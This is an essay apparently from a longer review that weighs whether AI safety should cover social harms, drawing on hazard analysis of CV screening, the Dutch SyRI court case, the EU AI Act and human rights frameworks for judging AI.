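- Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others.
- Interpersonal harm damages relationships or individuals, and includes loss of privacy.
- Social system harm affects society at large.

In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) went further, dividing harms into nine categories and 69 subcategories. They drew on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues, and tested drafts by having people label real cases and comparing the results. They complain that earlier lists reflect their creators' goals and define terms inconsistently. One of those lists, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, separates tangible harms from intangible ones. That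 distinction matters to engineers because they developed their methods for things they could see and count.

In a newsletter for safety engineers, Habli and McDermid of the University of York ask whether their profession can take on intangible harms. They point out that engineers have widened their list of harms before. Over the past two decades engineers began to consider stress and burnout among people such as air traffic controllers, and more recently they added ecological damage. Habli and McDermid then set out five possible scopes for AI safety and apply them to six scenarios.

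| Scope | What counts | Scenarios covered |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms | All six |
| Traditional | Physical and psychological harm to people, and physical damage to property and the environment | A self-driving car misreads stop signs and crashes |
| Refined | The traditional harms, including those that fall unequally | Adds health screening that works less well on dark skin |
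| Direct causation | The traditional harms, including those that a wider harm directly causes | Adds a clinical tool that weakens trust in doctors' judgement |
| Comprehensive | The traditional harms, including those to which a wider harm indirectly contributes | Adds fake news that erodes confidence in regulators, and possibly racially biased sentencing advice and content that undermines confidence in elections |

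Habli and McDermid favour the comprehensive scope because they find the traditional one too narrow and fear that the broad one would overwhelm existing methods. They say that biased sentencing advice only "might" be relevant, because they find its direct impact hard to establish, but a defendant who spends longer in prison because of race has suffered a fairly direct harm. Under the comprehensive scope, discrimination matters only if it helps to cause injury, distress or physical damage. Yet a 58-year-old whom hiring software unfairly rejects has lost something even if the rejection does not make them ill.

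Fearnley and colleagues, including Habli and McDermid, drew a firmer line between safety and ethics the next year. They agree that engineers must judge an AI system together with its users and surroundings, but they would add only psychological harm to the list of harms that safety covers. They define this broadly to include frustration and sadness, although they consider a system unsafe only when the risk of such harm is unacceptable. They would leave wider social harms to ethics, and they treat safe AI as one part of ethical AI.

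Their main reason is that analysts struggle to identify social harms or estimate their risk, because these harms are often indirect and slow, and depend on politics, culture and the economy. For psychological harm, by contrast, Fearnley and colleagues can draw a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of risk assessment. They put an unwanted event, abusive output from a chatbot, in the middle. Causes such as poor monitoring go on the left, with preventive measures such as adversarial testing between them and the event. Psychological harm goes on the right, with measures that limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot, between the event and the harm.

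The comparison is slightly unfair because it sets an easy psychological case against some of the hardest social ones. Psychological harms such as dependence on a chatbot can also develop slowly and vary with a person's circumstances. Some social harms are easier to measure, and an employer can quickly count how many older applicants reached a shortlist.

The York researchers separate safety from ethics, but the same style of argument can be used for both. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. Habli and McDermid have worked with colleagues on an equivalent pattern of argument for ethics, based on ethical principles. Fearnley and Habli think a wider idea of safety could improve safety cases, because developers would have to name the harms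 they considered and say for whom they had reduced them.

### A larger system to examine

The 2025 International AI Safety Report defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology replies that this describes reliability, which a single component can have, whereas safety depends on how all the components of the larger system behave together in their surroundings.

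Dobbe uses two examples to distinguish reliability from safety. Face recognition may work perfectly for somebody who uses it to persecute a minority, so a system can be unsafe even when its components are reliable. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but the overall system can still be safe because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe also criticises the report for describing harm from malfunctions as unintended by users. Once developers know that a model malfunctions in certain ways, they can foresee the harm, and Dobbe thinks they should not leave ordinary users to catch it.

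Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can state what safety requires without knowing where the model will be used. This goes too far, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison lowers the risk in many settings, even if it cannot guarantee safety in any of them. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that testing a model on its own cannot establish safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this claim, noting that some faults in AI agents may appear only in real use, in which case tests before release are inadequate.

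Defining the system more broadly can also reveal new harms. Raji and Dobbe discuss a privacy lawsuit against Netflix, which had released customers' viewing data for a contest to improve its recommendations. The harm came from a decision about how to build a model, not from a model malfunctioning, and people had legal recourse partly because US law protects video records unusually well. They also include harm to the poorly paid workers who label training data, some of it disturbing. Raji and Dobbe want the people a system affects to help set its safety requirements, which a small group of developers now usually decides.

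In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and their Google DeepMind colleagues turned the same idea into a plan for testing. They divide evaluation into three layers, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, evaluators test how often a model states falsehoods. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe the falsehoods, which may depend on who is using the system and how clearly it labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on society, such as falling trust in the news media.

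Weidinger and colleagues then gathered the evaluations of social and ethical risk they knew of that had been applied to generative AI by October 2023. Most were at the capability layer. Three-quarters tested only text, four evaluations tested audio and none tested video. Representational harm looked well covered, with 83 evaluations, but 60 dealt only with text and about one in six covered bias about gender and occupation. They found no coverage of age, disability, religion, nationality or social class. They admit their collection is probably incomplete.

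Later evidence suggests that the shortage at the outer layers matters. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as someone shown in a faked image. The most common causes were malicious use and undisclosed or unwelcome use. Press reports probably favour dramatic abuses over dull errors, so the true proportions may differ. Capability tests mainly protect users, for instance from a model's invented facts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a large review of what developers and outside evaluators report, cites earlier signs that reporting on bias and privacy remained patchy and that developers often left out environmental impacts.

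### What practitioners thought of safety engineering

Safety engineers have methods for studying a larger system, and a few researchers have asked whether these would work for social harms. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and showed them two of these methods.

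Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA, starts from the parts. Analysts list what each part or step should do, how it could fail, and what would follow. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity $S$, likelihood of occurrence $O$ and detection $D$, and multiply the scores into a risk priority number:

$$\mathrm{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

(Rismani and colleagues describe a high $D$ as meaning that detection is likely. The sum only makes sense the usual way round, with high scores for failures that are hard to detect.)

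Leveson's account of Stuxnet is based on System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts work back from losses to the commands that could cause them and map who or what controls each part of the system. STPA does not require them to estimate probabilities.

The practitioners liked the structure of both methods, since their own practice was improvised and varied between projects. FMEA resembled exercises that some already used, but it revealed little about the social setting. Many liked that STPA starts with people and losses, but one ethicist warned that its diagrams would replace social life with inadequate stand-ins. Others doubted that anyone could draw the boundary of a system with many uses, such as a large language model, or quantify social risks. One said that a future harm might be 10 percent or 90 percent likely and nobody would know which.

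The practitioners were at least as worried about their employers. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment may delay a launch. One product manager said firms would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" to use such methods.

These were first impressions from participants with no training in safety engineering. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method and ten discussing it. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) later adapted STPA to AI and found that it could reveal sources of harm in both development and use.

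### A hazard analysis of CV screening

Suppose a company uses software to rank CVs, and the software tends to reject older applicants. An analyst using STPA would begin with the loss, which is that qualified people miss a fair chance of a job because of their age. The company may add other losses, such as missing out on good staff or losing a court case.

A ranking that places older applicants below equally qualified younger ones is a hazard. It leads to a loss when the recruiter reads only the top of the list and overlooks the older applicants.

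The analyst then turns the hazard into a constraint that the company can check. Let $S=1$ mean that an applicant reaches the shortlist, $Q=1$ that the applicant is qualified, and $A=1$ that the applicant is over 50. One possible constraint is

$$P(S=1 \mid Q=1, A=0) - P(S=1 \mid Q=1, A=1) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap that the company and those it consults will tolerate, say three percentage points. If 300 of 1,000 qualified younger applicants reach the shortlist, and 36 of 200 qualified older ones, the rates are 30 and 18 percent. The gap is 12 points, so the system breaks the constraint.

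The next step is to identify unsafe actions. The software may reject a qualified older applicant, the recruiter may fail to review applicants below the cut-off, or the company may check for bias only after it has filled the jobs. A map of who controls what would also show where feedback is missing, because the company learns how its new employees perform but never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

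Unfair hiring may have several causes. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), three analysts examined a simplified, invented recruitment process and found eight fairness hazards. These included past inequalities that CVs and job descriptions carry forward, unbalanced data, poor handling of unusual careers, recruiters who trust the software too much, and stereotyped human judgement. Age bias, for example, could arise because a model that learned from a young workforce might treat an early graduation date as a bad sign.

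The analyst can now propose controls. Removing dates from CVs is obvious but weak, since a long list of previous jobs also reveals age. The company could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in clues to age, and a recruiter could read a random sample of the rejected applications. A manager could also be required and authorised to suspend the software whenever the gap exceeds three points. Like the speed limiter in Leveson's centrifuge example, this last control works whether the cause is old data, a careless update or tampering with the model.

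### Where the method strains

The example assumes that everyone agrees about the loss, which makes the analysis look simpler than it is. An employer may say that it values recent training and has nothing against older people, and an applicant may reply that this preference amounts to bias against them. They may also disagree about who is qualified. If the employer relies on past managers' ratings, it may build their prejudices into $Q$, much as the hospital algorithm built unequal care into its measure of need. Applicants could ask for a different constraint, such as equal shortlisting rates for everyone who applies. Andrus and colleagues point out that some fairness criteria cannot all be met at once, so choosing which to enforce requires a value judgement.

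The probability of social harm is also hard to estimate. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails from years of records, but nobody has comparable records for how often a new hiring tool will drive older people out of a profession. Analysts using STPA can look for hazards without estimating probability, but they need an estimate to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, which under the Guide 51 definition depends on the probability and severity of the harm. The analysts of the invented recruitment process did rate likelihood, but such ratings are judgements, and another team might make different ones.

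Many social harms also involve no single event that anyone would call an accident. One rejection does a job applicant little harm, but after fifty rejections the same person may take worse work or retire early. By then it is hard to say what any one piece of software contributed. Habli (2024) notes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that causes may lie anywhere from data collection to users' behaviour and wider social influences, which makes it harder to prevent harm or hold anyone responsible for it.

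Some harms are invisible in any single case. A recruiter who reads one rejected CV cannot see a 12-point gap, which exists only across hundreds of applicants. A single company's figures may also hide how much harm there is in the whole labour market. Suppose that a qualified older applicant applies to ten companies, each with an 18 percent chance of shortlisting that person. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is

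$$0.82^{10} \approx 0.14$$

If all ten companies use the same software and it ranks the applicant the same way each time, rejection by one means rejection by all ten, and the chance of that rises to 82 percent. Each company's records would look the same in both cases, so only someone who could compare the companies, such as a regulator or the software's vendor, could tell the cases apart.

### Whether engineers can work against social harm

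Some people say these difficulties put social harms outside engineering, but others usually reply that stakeholders have always chosen which losses count and have never limited them to injury. Leveson's definition covers pollution and failed missions. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to the ethics of AI, lists "loss of fairness" beside loss of assets and reputation. Google has used STPA to protect the reliability of its services, whose failure may injure nobody. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

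This reply answers the claim that engineers may work only on physical harm, but not Fearnley and colleagues' practical objection, which is stronger for some harms than for others. For CV screening, people can agree on a measurable limit and give a manager the power to enforce it. For declining trust in elections, there is no agreed measure and nobody controls all the causes, so a hazard analysis may produce little more than a list of worries. Hazard analysis also cannot settle whether a technology should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender, which hazard analysis could make only marginally safer without addressing the objection to automating that judgement at all.

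## Human rights as a standard for judging AI

A hazard analysis starts from a list of losses, and whoever writes the list can leave out the people a system harms. Human rights law provides a list written by states rather than by the hospital or employer doing the analysis. States agreed on its core between 1948 and 1966, in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two covenants, each since ratified by more than 150 states. It covers life, liberty, privacy, equality before the law, work, health and social security. An employer who adopts this list can't leave discrimination by CV-screening software out of the analysis.

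Human rights also place duties on someone. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) call states the "primary duty-bearers". States must respect rights themselves and protect people from abuse by others, including companies. Companies are expected to avoid infringing rights and to address any harm they are involved in, but this responsibility is weaker in law because the Principles are not binding. The United Nations' guide to them, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains that human rights treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on companies either. Whether a rejected job applicant can sue the maker of hiring software therefore depends mostly on national law.

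Finally, a person whose rights have been breached can claim a remedy. When researchers changed what the hospital algorithm predicted, they reduced its bias for future patients, which a safety engineer might reasonably have counted as controlling the hazard, but the change did not help patients who had already missed extra care. If a court found that the hospital had breached those patients' rights, the hospital would also owe them a remedy. The Guiding Principles mention apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, punishment of the wrongdoer and guarantees that the abuse will not happen again.

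States wrote the list of human rights in broad terms so that they could agree on it. The right to privacy, for example, includes no rule on how many government files about one person a computer may combine, so courts have to decide that case by case.

### Tolerable risk and justified interference

An engineer following Guide 51 reduces the risks of a system and asks whether society would tolerate what remains. In its simplest form, with $p_i$ for the probability of harm $i$, $s_i$ for its severity and $T$ for the tolerable limit, the test is

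$$\sum_i p_i s_i \le T$$

A lawyer applying the European Convention on Human Rights reasons differently. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, home and correspondence. To decide whether a government has breached it, a court asks:

1. Has the government interfered with the right?
2. Does the law allow the interference, in terms clear enough for people to foresee it?
3. Does the interference serve an aim that the Convention accepts, such as public safety, preventing crime or the country's economic wellbeing?
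4. Is it necessary in a democratic society? There must be a pressing social need, the intrusion must be in proportion to the aim, and no less intrusive method should be able to do the job.

If there is an interference with a right, the government has to pass every remaining step of the legal test. It can't make up for a missing legal basis by showing that the danger to people is tiny, whereas in an engineer's risk calculation a reduction in one risk can offset an increase in another.

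Human rights usually allow trade-offs, as engineering does, and the fourth step is itself a weighing of interests. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) explain in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* that the vast majority of human rights are "qualified", meaning that governments may restrict them under certain conditions. Free speech, for example, sometimes gives way to national security. Only a few rights are absolute, such as the right not to be tortured, which no public benefit can justify breaching. "Absolute" here means that a court will accept no excuse once torture has occurred, not that people must avoid any action with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to it.

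The more important difference is who bears the burden of proof. An analyst who wants a risk reduced usually has to show that the harm is likely or serious enough to matter. Under Article 8, the government has to justify the interference, so it may lose when nobody has good data on harm.

European law combined the two methods before it regulated AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to assess the risks that their use of personal data poses to people's "rights and freedoms".

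### Which harms come first

Companies often find more problems than they can fix at once, and the Guiding Principles call on them to start with the most severe. Severity depends on a harm's scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediability (the limits on restoring those people to their earlier position). A harm can be severe on any one of these grounds. Money counts as restoration only if it can return people to that earlier position.

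Probability matters much less here than it does in ordinary risk management. Suppose that a bank finds two faults in its software. One has a 90 percent chance of overcharging thousands of customers, whom the bank could refund. The other has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a few customers to the police as financiers of terrorism, and they might spend months in a cell. If the bank scores the severity of the faults at 10 and 100, the usual multiplication gives

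$$0.9 \times 10 = 9 \qquad 0.05 \times 100 = 5$$

and the overcharging comes first. The Guiding Principles would put the police reports first, because nobody can give back months in a cell. The United Nations guide says that low probability alone can't justify giving a severe impact lower priority. The bank would still have to fix the overcharging later, since the ranking decides only the order of work.

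The guide also says there is "no equivalent of a carbon off-set" for harm to human rights, whereas safety analysis allows benefits to offset harms. If a diagnostic program saves a hundred lives, that does not cancel its discrimination against other patients.

This ranking suits people who worry about AI catastrophes. Human extinction would be as severe as possible in scale, scope and irremediability, so a low probability would not justify delaying efforts to prevent it. But the rule has a weakness, because taken literally it would let any imaginable catastrophe take priority over harms that are certain to happen. The guide sets no probability below which a company may ignore a disaster.

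The UN human rights office has since applied the Principles to generative AI through its B-Tech project. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the project aims to get states and companies to focus on internationally agreed rights when they respond to the technology's effects.

### The SyRI case

The Netherlands used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It combined files from bodies such as municipalities, the tax authority and the immigration service. Civil society groups sued the State, and The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the Convention and had no binding effect.

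SyRI worked in two phases. A separate foundation collected the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. The software then compared the coded records with a risk model. According to the State, each warning sign was worth a number of points, with more for improbable signs, and the software flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off:

$$\sum_j w_j x_j \ge c$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if warning sign $j$ is present and 0 if it is not, $w_j$ is the number of points that sign carries, and $c$ is the cut-off. The foundation then decoded the flagged records and passed them to a government inspectorate, whose staff reviewed them in the second phase. If they agreed that somebody deserved investigation, the minister issued a risk report, which the authorities could keep for two years without telling that person.

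The State refused to disclose the signs, the points or the cut-off, even to the court, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described the model as a simple decision tree. The judges could not check this, but they accepted that SyRI was not using self-learning methods at the time, while noting that the law allowed them. Some people would therefore not call SyRI AI.

SyRI might well have passed a security test of whether outsiders could read or alter its data. On paper it had sensible protections, including coded records, a secure environment, duties of confidentiality and deadlines for destroying files. The case was not about a break-in, and the court did not examine how well these protections worked.

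A safety test would have looked for harm, which on the engineers' traditional list might mean little more than the distress of a wrongful investigation. A wider test would include discrimination and lost benefits. Suppose 100 of a district's 10,000 adults commit fraud. The software flags 80 of them, along with 198 (2 percent) of the 9,900 honest people. If reviewers then clear 150 of those 198, the authorities are left with 80 correct reports and 48 wrong ones. A safety analyst would ask whether that result is tolerable and whether the 48 people wrongly reported come disproportionately from one group.

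The judgment contains no error rates, so these numbers are invented. An inspector with confidential access to the model could have measured how often SyRI was wrong and about whom, which the judges never learned.

The judges could apply the human rights test without knowing SyRI's error rates. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The judges left open whether the law was clear and foreseeable enough, because they thought it failed the test on other grounds. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need. The State had put social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between 500 million and one billion euros, and the claimants did not dispute these figures. The judges also rejected the argument that the State had to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

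The judges found SyRI disproportionate. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to think of any personal data that it excluded. Each participating body decided for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed a whole project beforehand. The State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The judges saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on low income or an immigrant background, and because the model was secret, they could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anybody.

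The rights test also covered people whom a safety analyst might leave out by counting only wrongful suspicion as harm. In the invented district, the software does not flag 9,722 people, but the authorities still combine their files. In the SyRI case, The Hague District Court held that people should reasonably be able to trace what happens to their personal data even when no risk report follows.

Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, called the ruling a "clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems, ASIL reported, but it was narrower than that suggests. The judges condemned the law "in its current form" and said that using risk profiles does not always breach Article 8. A government that published its model and added an independent review might win, even if the software made the same mistakes. The court also refused to hear the claims of two individual authors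 who had joined the case, because they couldn't show that SyRI had processed their data. People struggle to prove that a secret system has affected them, and this case went ahead only because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of others.

### Safety and rights in official texts

Lawmakers have not settled whether a breach of rights is a kind of safety problem or a separate one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 aims to protect fundamental rights alongside health and safety from the harmful effects of AI. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the addition of fundamental rights as new, because the kind of EU product law the Act builds on had protected only health and safety.

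The Act applies the engineers' method to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. It defines risk as Guide 51 does, and it requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, to reduce the risks to all three until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Its definition of a "serious incident" also covers both safety and rights. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a similar definition of an "AI incident" in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024).

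| Harm to | EU AI Act: serious incident | OECD: AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| People | Death or serious harm to health | Injury or harm to health |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Rights | Breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
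| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property or the environment | Harm to property, communities or the environment |

The rights row of the EU definition omits the word "serious". Read literally, the definition counts the unlawful rejection of a single job applicant as a serious incident but may not count a broken wrist. The OECD avoids this by defining a "serious AI incident" separately and requiring rights violations to be serious too. Neither definition lists an attack on an AI system as a harm in itself, so a security breach counts only if it leads to one of the harms in the table.

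The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024. The treaty aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and treats risk management as a means of doing so. States that join must assess how severe and likely the effects on rights are, and provide accessible and effective remedies when AI leads to a violation. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and it lets each state choose how to deal with private companies.

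The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. A state must ratify a treaty before it is obliged to carry it out, and this one needed five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The EU also can't assume that the AI Act will be enough to implement the convention. *Retroactive implementation* argues that the two do not fully fit together, and points to remedies and the limits of product safety law.

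For about a year, the United States defined AI's risks to safety and to rights separately. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to identify "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, though a system could be both. AI was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. It was rights-impacting if it was a main basis for a decision that significantly affected a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to government services.

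Both kinds of AI required testing, an impact assessment and human oversight. For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to look for discrimination and reduce it, consult the people affected, tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, give them a way to appeal and, where practicable, let them opt out in favour of a human. Separate lists made sense because some of these safeguards, such as an appeals procedure, don't suit physical dangers such as explosions.

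In April 2025 the budget office replaced both categories with a single one, "high-impact" AI, for systems with significant effects on rights or safety. The new rules were simpler and kept testing, human oversight and appeals, but they dropped the duties that dealt only with rights, which were to reduce discrimination and offer an opt-out.

### Can product law protect rights?

Almost all the criticism of the AI Act's approach concerns its origins in product safety. Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, traces those origins to the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. The EU has increasingly used that power to write public interests, including fundamental rights, into the market's rules. So the Act protects people from discrimination partly through methods the EU developed for goods such as toys and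 machines. A company checks its product against technical standards, attaches a CE mark and may then sell it across the EU.

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety with rights protection can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. They cite three familiar problems: technology changes faster than law, regulators see a new problem through the categories they already use, and institutions tend to carry on as before. In another version of the article, they compare the Act to a medley and say it may deliver too little of both product safety and rights protection.

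IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* points out that product rules say in advance what a maker must do and usually rely on things that are easy to measure, whereas the content of a right emerges later, as lawyers argue over particular cases. For example, a laboratory can test whether a toy contains too much lead, but it can't determine the proper limit of free speech. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that nobody had ever used a CE mark to certify compliance with fundamental rights. Dobbe adds that product standards concentrate on technical measures, which can't deal with problems in the wider system around a model.

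Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objects that the duties with the most force are those an auditor can check, such as risk plans, quality systems and technical documents. A company could have all of these in place and still sell software that treats people unfairly.

Some campaigners go further. The Hermes Center (2026), which thinks the Act favours companies, says that people's rights "cannot be weighed against corporate interests". As a description of rights law this is too simple, because courts weigh most rights against other interests all the time, including economic ones. In the SyRI case, however, the judges weighed privacy against the interests of the public, and did so openly. Under the AI Act, a company makes the first judgment about how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable in a product that it wants to sell. (Other advocates reject the word "safety" for rights altogether.)

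The best reply to these objections is that product law applies before anyone is harmed, while courts can rule only afterwards. The law behind SyRI took effect in January 2014, and the groups sued in 2018. Officials had run five projects under the law by the time the court ruled against it in February 2020. The AI Act also leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so people can still sue under other laws when the checks fail.

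For some organisations those checks include a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must say whom the system will affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The Act mainly requires this assessment of public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer who buys CV-screening software would normally be exempt. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) overstates the requirement's scope by calling it mandatory for most organisations that use high-risk AI.

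It is also doubtful that the Act would have stopped SyRI. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and the State described SyRI in roughly those terms. Even if the Act had applied, the authorities would have assessed their own project, and one of the judges' objections was the lack of an independent review. The judges could apply Article 8 without deciding whether SyRI was AI.

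The reply works much better for nudification apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. An EU ban on these apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Such an app does what its user wants and may be perfectly secure, but it harms the person in the photograph, who may not know that the app exists. The harm is to dignity and privacy rather than to the body. Rights law can help that person after somebody has made the picture, while a product ban lets authorities act against the supplier beforehand. The ban also resembles an absolute right in that it allows no "acceptable" amount of the practice.

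But this case is unusually easy because the app's purpose is itself harmful. Hiring software has a legitimate purpose, and whether it breaches anyone's rights depends on how well it works and how an employer uses it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, introduced the ban. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, the argument that the Act brings checks before harm rests mostly on duties that do not yet apply.

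### Rights as limits on future AI

Bajgar and Horenovsky would use human rights to keep very capable AI safe in situations its designers never foresaw, a problem most rights lawyers have not worked on. They argue that people disagree much less about negative rights than about the "human values" that alignment researchers often talk of teaching AI. Negative rights protect a person from interference, and include the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. The proposal leaves out positive rights, which entitle people to be given something, such as education or a pension, because it would make little sense to require every AI system to provide pensions.

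Under the proposal, an AI system's owner chooses its goals, and negative rights limit how it may pursue them. To make the limits precise, Bajgar and Horenovsky define an action as respecting human rights if a particular court or similar body would judge that it does. This turns a philosophical question into a prediction, which developers could train a system to make using past cases and legal texts. The system would estimate how the court would rule on each plan and discard those it would probably rule against.

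A system that had to avoid every tiny chance of a violation could never act, so the proposal relies on large but finite penalties. If $U(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the owner and $\lambda$ is the penalty for a violation, the system would choose the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] - \lambda\,P(\text{violation} \mid a)$$

This avoids paralysis, but it weakens the claim that AI should never violate rights in pursuit of its goals. If the penalty is 10 million euros and a certain violation would earn the owner 12 million, the violation is the better choice under the formula. Bajgar and Horenovsky want penalties to be very high, perhaps a significant share of the owner's profits. But any finite penalty puts a price on a right, which is close to the offsetting that the UN guide forbids.

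They acknowledge other limits. Their paper offers no finished technical method, and parts of it assume that future systems will be able to predict the effects of their actions very well. It solves only part of the alignment problem, since a system that violates nobody's rights may still be useless or unpleasant. It also covers only civilian AI, not military or other security uses.

That last exclusion makes agreement easier to reach but less valuable. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect even authoritarian governments to sign up, because no government wants dangerous AI in its streets violating rights without being ordered to. That seems plausible for a robot that injures passers-by, but much less so for software that watches dissidents, because the government that would have to accept the limit ordered the surveillance.

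Focusing on negative rights also makes some cases difficult to judge. The hospital algorithm withheld extra care from people who needed it, but health care is mainly a positive right. Bajgar and Horenovsky would partly cover such cases, because a right to health care includes a negative right not to have one's access to it obstructed. However, they would include these negative aspects only where states agree on them, and they expect less agreement here than on purely negative rights.

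SyRI would pose another problem for their scheme. The judges objected mainly to the secrecy around the software and the lack of independent review, which only the government could have fixed. Even a program that predicted the ruling perfectly could at most have stopped itself from running.

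## Should AI safety cover every harm from AI?

Once "safety" includes discrimination and breaches of rights as well as injury, it is hard to say where it should stop. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a simple but very broad definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Projects on biased risk scores and on human extinction both count, regardless of whether the harm is happening now or which methods the researchers use.

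Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that these researchers often act as though it were false. To explain how, Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from philosophy between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which they use in practice to decide cases. A conference organiser who defines safety as preventing harm but sends every paper on bias to a different conference has a broad manifest concept and a narrow operative one.

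Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two rival concepts of AI safety. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard analysis. They find the Engineering Conception in the testing plan by Weidinger and colleagues, which would unite AI ethics and AI safety under safety engineering.

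Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not rest their case on history or ordinary usage. They ask which concept it would be best to have, an approach that philosophers call conceptual engineering. Their argument has four steps:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together, and using it should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. The aim of reducing harm explains why they belong together. Each rival leaves out work that people in the field regard as central.
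3. A research community that ranks projects and experts only by what they contribute to reducing harm will prevent more harm than one that rules some of them out first.
4. The Safety Conception therefore serves both purposes best, and any narrower or wider concept would do worse.

The second step relies on examples. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Work on resisting adversarial inputs, or on interpretability (finding out how a model turns its inputs into outputs), has no special connection with catastrophe, so a strict Catastrophic Conception would exclude a lot of it. The Engineering Conception would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, as well as proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them.

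Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that research on social harms should appear at the same conferences as research on catastrophes, that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider safety proposals that do not mention extinction.

### What the wide meaning leaves out

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", as Fearnley and Habli recount. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception is narrower. It leaves out justice for people whom AI has already harmed, the use of AI to help people flourish, and questions about power and legitimacy, such as who may use AI to govern whom.

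They also leave out transparency when people value it for its own sake. If a bank tells a rejected borrower which facts would have changed its decision, the borrower may find it easier to understand or challenge that decision. But the explanation won't necessarily make the bank's next decision less harmful.

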